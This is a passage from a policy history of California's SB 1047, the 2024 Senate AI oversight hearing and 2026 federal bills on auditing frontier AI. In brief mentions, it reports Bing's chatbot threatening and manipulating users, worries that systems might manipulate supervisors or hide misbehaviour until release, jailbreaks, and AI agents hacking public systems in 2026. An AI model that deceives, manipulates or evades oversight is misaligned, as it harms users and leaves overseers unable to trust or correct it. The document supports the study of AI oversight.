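The same amendments that removed most of the state's power to act early also gave the public more information. Companies now had to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of sending them to the Frontier Model Division, as the earlier text required. The August changes also replaced the division's planned guidance for auditors with binding state rules and added penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

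### Saunders and Kokotajlo's letter

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both legislative houses within a day or two of OpenAI's opposition becoming public. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, they said they had joined the company to help make its systems safe and had resigned because they "lost trust" that it would develop them "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's lobbying.

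They made five charges against the company:

1. It had threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity unless they gave up the right to criticise it.
2. It had allowed the early release of GPT-4 in India, in violation of its internal safety procedures.
3. It had supplied the technology for Bing's chatbot, which then threatened users and tried to manipulate them.
4. It had claimed to have strict security despite a major breach, and had dismissed a colleague partly for raising concerns about security.
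5. It had lost prominent safety researchers, including Leike, who said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The evidence for these charges varies. OpenAI had already withdrawn the equity threat, and Microsoft had reversed its denial about India. The evidence for the charge about the dismissal is weaker. The copy of the letter dated 22 August, Saunders and Kokotajlo's *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), supports it with a link to an interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, the dismissed researcher and a party to the dispute. Most of the other links lead to press reports and Altman's Senate testimony. Readers could check the charges, but the letter disclosed little new information.

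Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe. They attributed this to nobody having yet built "truly dangerous systems", not to safety processes that could handle them. Their explanation is open to challenge, since a company that cuts corners on a chatbot might take more care with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. But the company would probably also face more competitive pressure to release that model, and if it is used to making exceptions, it may find it hard to stop.

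They supported the bill because it would make companies publish the protocol, protect whistleblowers and create possible consequences for companies that misled the public. They did not mention audits. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that Kokotajlo thought employees were in the best position to guard against the dangers of advanced AI. They made a similar point in the letter, writing that if a developer does something seriously unsafe, its employees "will be the first to know". They also praised the bill for protecting only disclosures to government officials, which they called a careful balance with companies' intellectual property. This was narrower than the protection they had wanted in June, which would have covered people who went public after other routes failed.

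In the rest of the letter, Saunders and Kokotajlo responded to OpenAI's call for federal rules instead of state ones. They called the federal proposals OpenAI cited "woefully inadequate". None protected whistleblowers or would stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They argued that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful AI regulation, and that if it ever did, federal law could override California's.

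The former employees dismissed as "contrived" the warning that AI developers would leave California. OpenAI had similarly threatened to leave the European Union over its AI Act, but stayed. The former employees also wrote that leaving California would not exempt developers from the bill, because it covered anyone who did business in the state. The bill's definition of a developer supports them because it mentions no location, so Tech.co was probably wrong to report that the bill covered only developers based in California.

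They also quoted Altman, who had once promised to "aggressively support all regulation". An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch, in an article reposted as *Disappointed but not surprised*, that the company strongly disagreed with this account of its position, and pointed to AI bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. Those endorsements show that the company was not against all regulation, but supporting several bills that might never pass is a much smaller commitment than supporting one that is close to reaching the governor.

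### The changes Anthropic sought

Saunders and Kokotajlo thought Anthropic had behaved better than OpenAI. Anthropic had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then judged the amended bill likely to do more good than harm. They disagreed with "some changes that Anthropic requested", but did not say which. Anthropic (2024) had set out its requests in a letter on 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The table compares the main requests with the bill's final text.

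| Anthropic's request | In the final text? |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though an existing agency and the board kept some of its duties |
| Allow enforcement before any harm only over missing, unimplemented or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but courts could issue orders earlier |
| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in deciding whether a company took reasonable care | Yes |
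| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing for AI models and computing power | Yes |
| Protect only workers who report false statements about a protocol or failure to follow it | No |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | No |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud computing customers | No |

The whistleblower request seems the most likely cause of the disagreement. Anthropic's version would have protected the engineer if she reported that her company had lied about its protocol or ignored it, but not if she reported that the protocol was inadequate, which was her actual complaint. Anthropic worried that a broad clause would encourage spurious complaints that leaked secrets or disrupted companies over matters barely connected to catastrophe.

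Anthropic's wider proposal was to let companies write their own protocols and hold them liable if a bad one led to a catastrophe. It argued that nobody yet knew what good practice looked like, so regulators might force companies into useless precautions. As evidence, it said that its senior staff had spent months drafting its safety framework, and that applying the framework to a first product launch still exposed many ambiguities. This is a good argument for flexible rules but a weaker one for waiting until after the harm, because a company that has contributed to mass casualties may be unable to pay the damages, and liability deters less when the damages would exceed everything the company owns.

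By 21 August Anthropic had decided that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried about the audits, among other things. Auditors had to judge whether companies had taken reasonable care, and the state could issue binding rules for auditors. Anthropic feared that the state might use the audits to impose the kind of standards the company had not wanted it to set. Anthropic did not oppose outside auditors in principle, and in the same letter it named them as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

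### The statement of 9 September

The larger group of employees spoke up after both houses had passed the bill, when only Newsom could still stop it. In a short statement, they warned that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They said it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier AI companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards, according to Axios. They also called the bill "a meaningful step forward", according to Tech.co.

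The list of signers seems to have grown from 113 to about 120. The bill's sponsors later wrote of "120+ employees at frontier AI companies", although the list included former employees. Of the 37 signers who worked for companies opposing the bill, 19 were at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta, according to the San Francisco Standard, as quoted by Tech.co.

These 37 people, about a third of the first 113, are the most informative signers because they publicly contradicted their employers on a current political question. Some of them worked at a company that had recently threatened the equity of departing critics. Some people on the list signed anonymously. Several of the best-known signers risked less. Chris Olah was a co-founder of Anthropic, which leaned towards the bill, and Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, supported it. Geoffrey Hinton had left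 Google, and Leike had left OpenAI. But 37 people are a small fraction of the staff of three large companies, and the list does not show what their colleagues thought.

In the quoted passages, the signers endorsed testing by the companies themselves. The bill also required companies to hire an outside auditor. Anyone who backed the bill backed that requirement, but some may have signed for the whistleblower protections or because they thought a flawed law was better than none. The statement shows that more than a hundred insiders thought the bill's demands on companies were workable, but it is much weaker evidence that they specifically wanted mandatory external oversight.

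### The case against the bill

OpenAI mainly objected to a state regulating frontier AI. Its spokesperson argued that such rules belonged at the federal level because they affected national security and competitiveness. There is a good case for that. Judging whether a model helps with a nuclear or biological weapon may require classified knowledge that federal agencies have and California's do not. State-by-state regulation could also leave a developer facing fifty sets of rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) likewise called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal efforts.

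On 21 August, Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI's letter did not "criticize a single provision of the bill". If he was right, OpenAI's objection would have applied equally to a perfect state law. It would then have been persuasive only if Congress was likely to act, and more than two years later Congress still has not passed a comparable law.

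Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, and seven other California Democrats in the House also opposed SB 1047, partly because they thought it lacked input from technology experts. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco Mayor London Breed opposed it as well.

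In arguments reproduced by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its high-risk uses. It said developers would have to foresee how others might use their models and could face liability for failing to stop them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would discourage investment, weaken America's lead in technology and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Few start-ups could spend $100 million on training, but investors still had reason to care because many start-ups build their products on larger companies' models and would suffer if those companies released fewer of them.

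Some of this criticism improved the bill. An early version exempted models that developers could show to be safe, but required developers to decide this before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. The committee removed the exemption and gave all developers of covered models the same basic duties.

Open-source developers, who publish models for others to download and change, had the most serious complaint. Even after the August amendments, the bill required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models would not cause critical harm. But modifying a model can take very little data. The committee cited OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), begin to change a model's behaviour. GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million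 times as many, according to a leaked and possibly unreliable figure. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through all the fine-tuning that the June bill would have left the developer responsible for.

A company that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back, and if anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards, reasonable care might mean not publishing at all. The AI Alliance, which supports open development, warned of growing reliance on proprietary systems and asked for a veto. *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* predicted "unintended consequences". The bill's supporters could reply that if an open model could help a stranger kill thousands of people, the law should prevent its publication. The two sides disagreed largely about whether models above the bill's threshold would be that dangerous, and in 2024 there was little evidence either way. The committee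 estimated that the most advanced existing models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to reach the threshold.

The "reasonable care" standard eased the problem because it required sensible precautions rather than a guarantee. But a developer would not have known which precautions counted as sensible until a court ruled.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom hinted at his decision earlier in September, when he told a Salesforce conference that the bill would have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence 'Safety' Bill*. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave different formal reasons, objecting mainly that the bill used size and cost to decide which models to regulate. Smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained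 that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

Newsom was right about a weakness in the thresholds. The bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train, and the state agency could not have changed that. But this is a reason to cover more models, and Newsom did not explain why leaving out cheaper models made it wrong to regulate the most expensive ones.

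His point about high-risk settings fits some harms much better than others. A hiring system may discriminate because of where and how an employer uses it, but a model that can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous in an ordinary chat window. The bill also placed its duties on the developer of a model, not on each business using it for a basic task.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that a law for California alone might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence and science. He did not mention the audits or the whistleblower protections. In the sponsors' press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), Wiener complained that, in Newsom's view, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too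 far", and that the governor's office could have raised these points while there was still time to amend it.

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, one of the researchers sceptical of the former employees' fears, and other experts for advice on new safeguards. Their report later helped shape SB 53, the narrower law California passed in 2025.

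### What the former employees influenced

The best evidence that the former employees influenced SB 1047 dates from June, before either letter about the bill. The Assembly committee's analysis, published within two weeks of the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, begins by quoting three paragraphs from it. The analysis then describes the bill as a way to strengthen the "weak obligations" to share information that the signers had complained about. It gets two details wrong, dating the letter to 2 June and calling all the signers OpenAI employees.

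The same analysis proposed compulsory audits from 2028, but there is no sign that the former employees' letter caused this amendment. The committee's explanation of the amendment does not mention the letter, which had not asked for audits, and the bill already contained the optional scheme for outside auditing. The letter gave the committee a timely way to introduce its case, but the committee also quoted a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that heads of AI companies had signed.

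The bill was also doing well without the former employees. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* records that the Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, two weeks before the June letter. The privacy committee approved it 8–0 on 18 June and the judiciary committee 9–1 on 2 July. The Assembly passed it 49–15, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. When it returned to the Senate, the vote was 29–9, according to the same office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Opposition therefore grew during the summer the former employees campaigned, but so did lobbying against the bill, and the senators were voting on a different text.

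The former employees are more likely to have influenced the whistleblower clause. According to the committee's June summary, the bill protected employees who told the attorney general that a developer was breaking the bill's rules. The final version also protected those who reported dangers that broke no law, a gap the June letter had identified. The committee's analysis also records Wiener's promise to work with the judiciary committee to expand whistleblower protections. The demand in the letter, a prominent citation and a matching change that summer make influence plausible but do not prove it, because the sponsors or the judiciary committee could have wanted the same change for their own reasons.

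Saunders and Kokotajlo's August letter came too late to have much effect on the text, which the Assembly amended for the last time on 22 August. Anthropic's influence is far easier to see. It asked for specific changes in July, the legislature made several of them in August, and Anthropic then wrote that many of its amendments had been adopted. Other critics had asked for some of the same changes, so Anthropic was not solely responsible for them. But it could bargain over the wording because the bill's author wanted its support, whereas Saunders and Kokotajlo already supported the bill.

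The September statement was meant to persuade Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill. He did not respond to the employees in his veto message, and any part of the large coalition behind the bill could have prompted his concessions about the need for safeguards. By the sponsors' count, more than 4,000 supporters called his office that month and more than 7,000 people signed a petition. Unions, Hollywood artists and over 70 academic researchers also backed the bill.

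On the day of the veto, the sponsors offered reporters interviews with the former OpenAI employees Cullen O'Keefe, Jeffrey Wu and Saunders. Saunders had made his case to the US Senate twelve days earlier.

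## The Senate hearing of 17 September 2024

Four critics of the AI industry testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law while SB 1047 was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists the witnesses as Toner, Mitchell, Saunders and Harris. Saunders was the only former OpenAI employee among them.

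This was the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing in that Congress, and executives, including Altman, had appeared at earlier ones. Hawley thought the new witnesses had less reason to give an overly favourable account (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). But they had affiliations of their own. Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Harris advised a Californian group that drafts technology bills. The witnesses were under oath, which gave them a strong reason not to lie, but some of their evidence came from newspaper reports rather than from what they had seen themselves.

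### What each witness asked for

Saunders came closest of the four to asking for mandatory external oversight. He wanted the law to require third-party testing before and after deployment. He said the results "must be shared" but did not say with whom, and sharing them with a regulator would be a much smaller step than publishing them. He also wanted an independent oversight organisation, transparency requirements, and a government contact point where insiders could safely report problems.

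Under questioning, Saunders said he wanted a law to enforce the kind of if-then commitments that companies had begun to make voluntarily, with extra requirements once tests showed that a model had a specified dangerous capability. He wanted the rules settled in advance, because a company that has spent billions of dollars on a finished system will find it very hard to hold it back on the basis of a rushed test. He also said that people could still "jailbreak" every AI system, or trick it into giving help that its developer had tried to block. This is a good reason to keep testing after release, since users may find a trick that the first testers missed.

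Toner proposed six measures, which she called light-touch:

1. transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI systems
2. public funding for research on measuring AI and making it safe
3. support for third-party auditing, for example by requiring audits of some systems and creating a federal authority to license auditors
4. stronger whistleblower protections
5. more technical expertise in government
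6. clearer rules on who is liable for harm

She saw the six measures as groundwork that would let the government increase its oversight as AI advanced. She did not specify which systems would need an audit or propose that a failed audit should stop a release. Her transparency list included "internal deployments", meaning a company's own use of its models. A rule that applied only at public release would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

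Harris cared most about whether a law's requirements were binding. He said he had repeatedly seen technology lobbyists in California get "shall" changed to "may" at the last minute, which makes a requirement optional. He considered it essential that companies be liable for their products and that AI-generated content carry hard-to-remove data showing where it came from.

Harris also backed licensing during questioning. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked what good a licence would do. Harris replied that a doctor or lawyer who violates the profession's code can lose the right to practise, and that licensing could work the same way in AI. His suggested code would forbid systems that harm people, discriminate or give harmful false advice. An auditor would need far more specific rules before failing a company, though most people would agree with these.

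In *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee*, Mitchell (2024) suggested regulating what companies must show instead of what they must do. For instance, a developer might have to show that its model works equally well for different groups of people, but could choose how to achieve that. Mitchell wanted companies to keep and disclose records of their training data, training, evaluation and deployment, which outsiders could audit.

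She also asked the government to create or fund an independent group to assess systems' social impact, and stressed that experts in fields such as medicine and weapons should test systems before wide release. Such a group could provide missing expertise, for example in biology.

Mitchell argued for documenting training data on the grounds that a model's behaviour is largely predictable from it. If the data include instructions for making bombs, the model can probably explain how to make one. She thought the same approach would help with existential risks. But Saunders worried about systems that find new ways to manipulate their supervisors, or hide misbehaviour until after release. A record of the training data might give little warning of such behaviour, so testers would still need to examine the finished model.

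### What Saunders had seen for himself

His most serious first-hand claim was that, for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, weaknesses in its systems would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. In the transcript, he says "employees" instead of "engineers". He did not describe the weaknesses, date them or allege that anyone had used them.

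A thief with a copy of a model can remove its safeguards and use it where the developer can't monitor it. The senators could not check the claim that day. An outside security audit could have checked it without publishing the details, so the claim was a good argument for audits even to someone unsure whether it was true.

Saunders had also worked on the superalignment team, whose members, he said, "had to figure it out as we went along". He told the senators that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Saunders had left three months before Leike, his former manager, so his account of those later departures must have come from colleagues or public statements.

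His description of OpenAI's launches better supported the case for outside testing. He said the company often promised customers a release date first, then did as much safety work as time and office politics allowed. He said it was also reluctant to adopt more secure systems because they would slow its researchers down. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour.

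Witnesses from two other companies described related incentives. Mitchell said that at Google nobody won promotion for "the bad headlines that never exist". Harris recalled meeting someone early in his time at Facebook who avoided teams like his because their members had nothing to show at performance reviews. When safety work succeeds, the only result is that nothing goes wrong. These accounts support one another well because they come from people with different jobs and different worries about AI.

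Saunders's claims about OpenAI's newest model, which he called GPT-o1, had weaker support. He said it was the first to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had announced the model days before the hearing, seven months after he left, so he could not have seen the testing behind this claim as an employee. He also gave an informed guess of at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, and said that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms.

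### What Toner knew from the board

In her written testimony, Toner said that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples that she said had been publicly reported.

The first concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to coordinate safety between OpenAI and Microsoft when Microsoft used OpenAI's technology. Toner said that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. She was an OpenAI director at the time, but confidentiality obligations limited what she could say, and the senators could not tell how much she had learned as a director and how much she had read. Microsoft had already withdrawn its denial, so the core of the story was no longer in serious dispute.

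It is less clear who was to blame. Toner called the launch a breach by Microsoft, whereas Saunders and Kokotajlo had accused OpenAI of allowing it. On either account, an internal safety check failed because a business partner preparing a big launch could ignore it. Microsoft would have risked more by ignoring a legal requirement for outside approval.

Toner's second example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event that might otherwise have drawn more attention. She said that people inside the company had raised concerns that it could not fully meet its safety commitments before the launch. She had left the board six months earlier, so she had no inside view of the launch. Her account is compatible with OpenAI's assurance to senators that it had consulted outside experts on the model, since a company can consult many experts and still give them too little time.

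Hawley then read out part of Altman's 2023 testimony to the same subcommittee. Altman had said that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tested it extensively, engaged outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits", and put strong safety monitoring in place. Hawley asked Toner whether this was accurate.

She said the company's activities could accurately be described that way. The important questions, she said, were how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. A safety team might help design a product from the start, or might receive it a couple of weeks before launch and be told to do what it could. She said this was an illustration drawn from across the industry, not an allegation about a particular OpenAI launch.

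This was a significant concession. Earlier in 2024 Toner had said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, and Hawley had just quoted her saying so. She could have used his question to accuse Altman of misleading the Senate as well. Her restraint makes her other evidence more credible. It also makes the case for outside standards better than an accusation would have done, because it shows how little Altman's assurance had committed OpenAI to. A company can truthfully say it has had independent audits when the auditors saw very little. (Toner testified again in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit.)

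Hawley also asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions about how fast AI would advance were right, and was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong. She added that people at several companies had told her they wanted outside rules they could point to when commercial pressure pushed them to move faster.

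### Harris on broken promises

Harris argued that voluntary self-regulation does not work. His main example was Facebook's decision in 2018 to show its users fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok supplied the videos instead, and Facebook and Instagram were soon promoting similar ones to win back their audience. Facebook had acted responsibly and lost part of its audience to a competitor that did not, whereas a binding rule would have applied to both companies.

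Harris's second example concerned a set of principles on preventing the use of child sexual abuse material in AI models. Several AI companies had signed it, and Harris believed that Hugging Face, the employer of fellow witness Mitchell, was one of them. The previous December, Stanford researchers had found such images in AI training data. Harris said one of the models trained on them was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that anyone could download. He said little happened until months later, when he contacted the companies involved while preparing an article. One of them, Runway ML, then removed its copy, but Hugging Face still hosted other versions. Mitchell, who was testifying in a personal capacity, said she hadn't known and wanted to follow up.

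Harris opposed exempting open-weight models from any AI law, because developers cannot take back a model once they publish its weights. Mitchell disagreed in part, saying that openness is a matter of degree. Hugging Face could, for example, require people to identify themselves or complete training before they download a model.

### Competition with China

Senators had often heard that regulation would hand China the lead in AI. Toner, who had researched Chinese AI and lived in Beijing, thought companies used this argument as an all-purpose excuse. She said that China regulated its own AI industry fairly heavily, was scrambling to catch up, and faced economic problems and American limits on chip exports. She also argued that sensible rules could help American companies, because people who distrusted AI were less willing to use it. She cited as a precedent the rules that made banks pay for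 credit card fraud, which led them to invent better card security.

This is a good reply to the claim that all regulation helps China. It is weaker as a defence of a particular rule that would delay American releases by months, since the harm from a delay depends on the size of the American lead. Toner seemed to recognise this, and said that some badly designed regulation does inhibit innovation.

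Saunders answered differently, arguing that if a foreign government steals a model before its developer understands what the model can do, the lead disappears and both countries have a dangerous system. He said OpenAI had been vulnerable to such theft, so a company worried about China should have wanted better security, even if it slowed development somewhat.

The argument was still being made in September 2026, when House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said companies could "self-police" and should slow down if they wanted to. None of the four witnesses in 2024 had asked for a moratorium.

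### Who would do the testing

Senator Durbin doubted the government's expertise. Mitchell replied that it could hire the people it needed, although large technology companies were offering million-dollar pay packages. She suggested that government staff bound by non-disclosure agreements might work inside a company, or audit it, so that they could "lift the hood". Harris wanted higher federal pay and more money for the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body in the Commerce Department. Toner blamed the hiring process more than the salaries, saying she knew several people who wanted to work for the government but had found the process impossible.

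Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked about the institute's new agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which the companies would share models with its researchers before and after release. The agreements seemed similar to what Saunders was asking for, but they were voluntary. Toner and Mitchell welcomed them but had not seen the details. Toner said their success would depend on when the testers got access and what they could examine. She expected much of the testing to happen in private, so Congress would have to ask the institute whether it was getting the access, money and staff it needed. Mitchell hoped that independent testers would reveal where a system worked and failed, because companies had an incentive to report that their systems worked well.

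A month later BSA, the software industry's trade group, publicly opposed third-party audits of AI models. Its policy chief, Aaron Cooper, argued that an audit means nothing until there is a standard to audit against (Ng, 2024, *BSA Calls for Congress To Follow Globally Interoperable Standards When Developing Legislation*). BSA wanted companies to conduct impact assessments instead.

Cooper had a point about standards, as Toner conceded in her testimony, but an auditor doesn't need a universal one to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether hundreds of employees could copy its best model. BSA's alternative, impact assessments, also left the work to the companies. These assessments can turn up real problems, but outsiders still need a way to check whether a company did them honestly.

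### Whose accounts the senators heard

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted testimony from all six of the subcommittee's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 into recurring themes and concluded that the industry had shaped how senators understood the technology. According to Leach, senators picked up three ideas from company representatives: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must win a contest with other countries.

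The study's best evidence is a change in wording between two hearings. Altman told the subcommittee that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", treating a possible benefit as an accepted one. Leach argues that claims like this made present harms seem worth tolerating.

The exact share of industry witnesses is uncertain, because Leach says that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants but also lists 21 witnesses. Even ten of 21 is nearly half. It is also fairly weak evidence of influence when a senator says something similar to what a company representative said, since the senator could have got the idea elsewhere.

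Leach's quoted examples all come from the five earlier hearings, and the insiders fit the pattern only partly. Toner directly attacked the argument about China. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended, reports that the witnesses stressed it was not too late to act, which is hard to reconcile with inevitability. Mitchell doubted that AGI was a sensible goal and preferred models built for particular tasks. Saunders and Toner, however, shared the companies' belief that AGI might arrive within a few years, though they drew the opposite conclusion about regulation. A senator who rejected that belief would have had less reason to accept their case.

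All four witnesses had worked for technology companies or sat on the board of one. They could describe what went on inside these companies, but nobody on the panel represented workers whose jobs AI might replace or communities near data centres. Leach's criticism about who gets to define the problem applies to this hearing too, even though the witnesses were critics of the industry.

### The Blumenthal and Hawley framework

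Blumenthal and Hawley had published their framework a year before the hearing. IAPP's *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation* lists its principles as Blumenthal presented them: licences for companies developing high-risk AI, an independent oversight body, transparency requirements and liability for harm. Saunders, Toner and Harris all praised the framework in 2024, and Harris urged the senators to turn it into law.

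On these points, the senators influenced the witnesses more than the reverse. Saunders cited the framework as a way to get what he wanted. Harris said he would have recommended licensing and liability anyway, but the framework he was endorsing already contained both. Blumenthal told Durbin that he hoped to have the text of a bill "very, very shortly".

In a discussion of whistleblowers, Toner made the same point as the "Right to Warn" letter about dangers that break no law. Blumenthal called this very important and restated it in his own words, the clearest sign of a senator taking up a witness's point. Three senators who questioned the witnesses that day, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, co-sponsored Grassley's whistleblower bill eight months later. The hearing may have contributed to the bill, but the letter came before the hearing, and Grassley had been interested in the issue for much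 longer.

In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, a bill on evaluating AI risks. According to Roll Call, it would require the Energy Department to set up a programme to test advanced AI and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. This is closer to Saunders's main request than the framework's list of principles was, and it would put the testing outside the companies. The department is well suited to the work because it runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and can handle classified information.

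The match with Saunders's testimony suggests that he may have influenced the senators, but they later gave a different reason for acting. In September 2026 they asked congressional leaders for a vote on the bill. In the parts of their letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they cited recent incidents in which groups of AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Saunders had warned in 2024 that AI systems might carry out cyberattacks on their own, but by 2026 the senators could cite actual attacks instead of his forecast.

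Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally, and that he wanted the bill to put "a little more process around it" so that it would continue. But President Trump called the alarm about AI a hoax, and Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November elections.

Insiders seem to have had some effect that month. Solender links a burst of bipartisan activity to current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees who had gone public a week earlier with fears about their own products. Their warnings revived existing bills, including one from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to require a human-operated "kill switch" in powerful AI systems. It is much harder to attribute this activity to testimony from two years earlier.

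### The federal proposals of 2026

Several more bills followed in 2026. One from June would make frontier developers report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The table compares the main proposals for outside testing or audits.

| Proposal | Who would check | Other main terms | Status in early December 2026 |
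|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | An Energy Department testing programme | Assessment of serious risks, including loss of control | Not law; sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| FRONTIER Act, original version | Independent auditors | Model cards, risk frameworks and incident reports; states' AI development laws overridden for three years | Not law; Trahan has produced a revised version |
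| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Not law; no formal Republican co-lead |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before release | Not law; newly introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Federal safety standards; Commerce Secretary could block release | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

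Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five co-sponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have placed heavier duties on larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Some safety advocates and Democrats disliked it because it would have overridden state laws. Congress also moved slowly, and by 17 September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee during the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

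Trahan's revised version, like the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, drops the override of stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, which goes further than anything Toner asked for in 2024.

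The three bills differ most in who does the checking. In the example of the missing biologist, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators at the company to test the model before it was deployed, even internally. They could bring in a biologist, and the Commerce Secretary could stop the release if the result was bad enough. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on an independent verification organisation to find the same gap. It could be just as capable of finding it, but if the company chose and paid it, it would have a reason to be less thorough. The revised FRONTIER Act would also give it no binding federal safety standard to apply.

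Some of these ideas closely resemble the 2024 testimony. Mitchell had suggested that government staff might work inside AI companies under non-disclosure agreements, and Toner had wanted developers to disclose internal deployments. The original FRONTIER Act would have required model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limits and which Mitchell helped invent at Google. But model cards were already common in the industry before she testified. Hashim and colleagues do not mention the 2024 hearing in their account of the three bills, and neither does Roll Call in its survey of the options before Congress. Similar wording two years later, after a series of alarming incidents, is not much evidence that the bills' drafters drew on the testimony.

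The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with bipartisan support. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, wrote the draft with Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, as Harris might have hoped. It would also let the government limit how quickly a company's models gain new capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

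The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This requirement is close to what Toner wanted, but doesn't include federal licensing of the auditors. A later administration could abandon the policy without Congress's approval.

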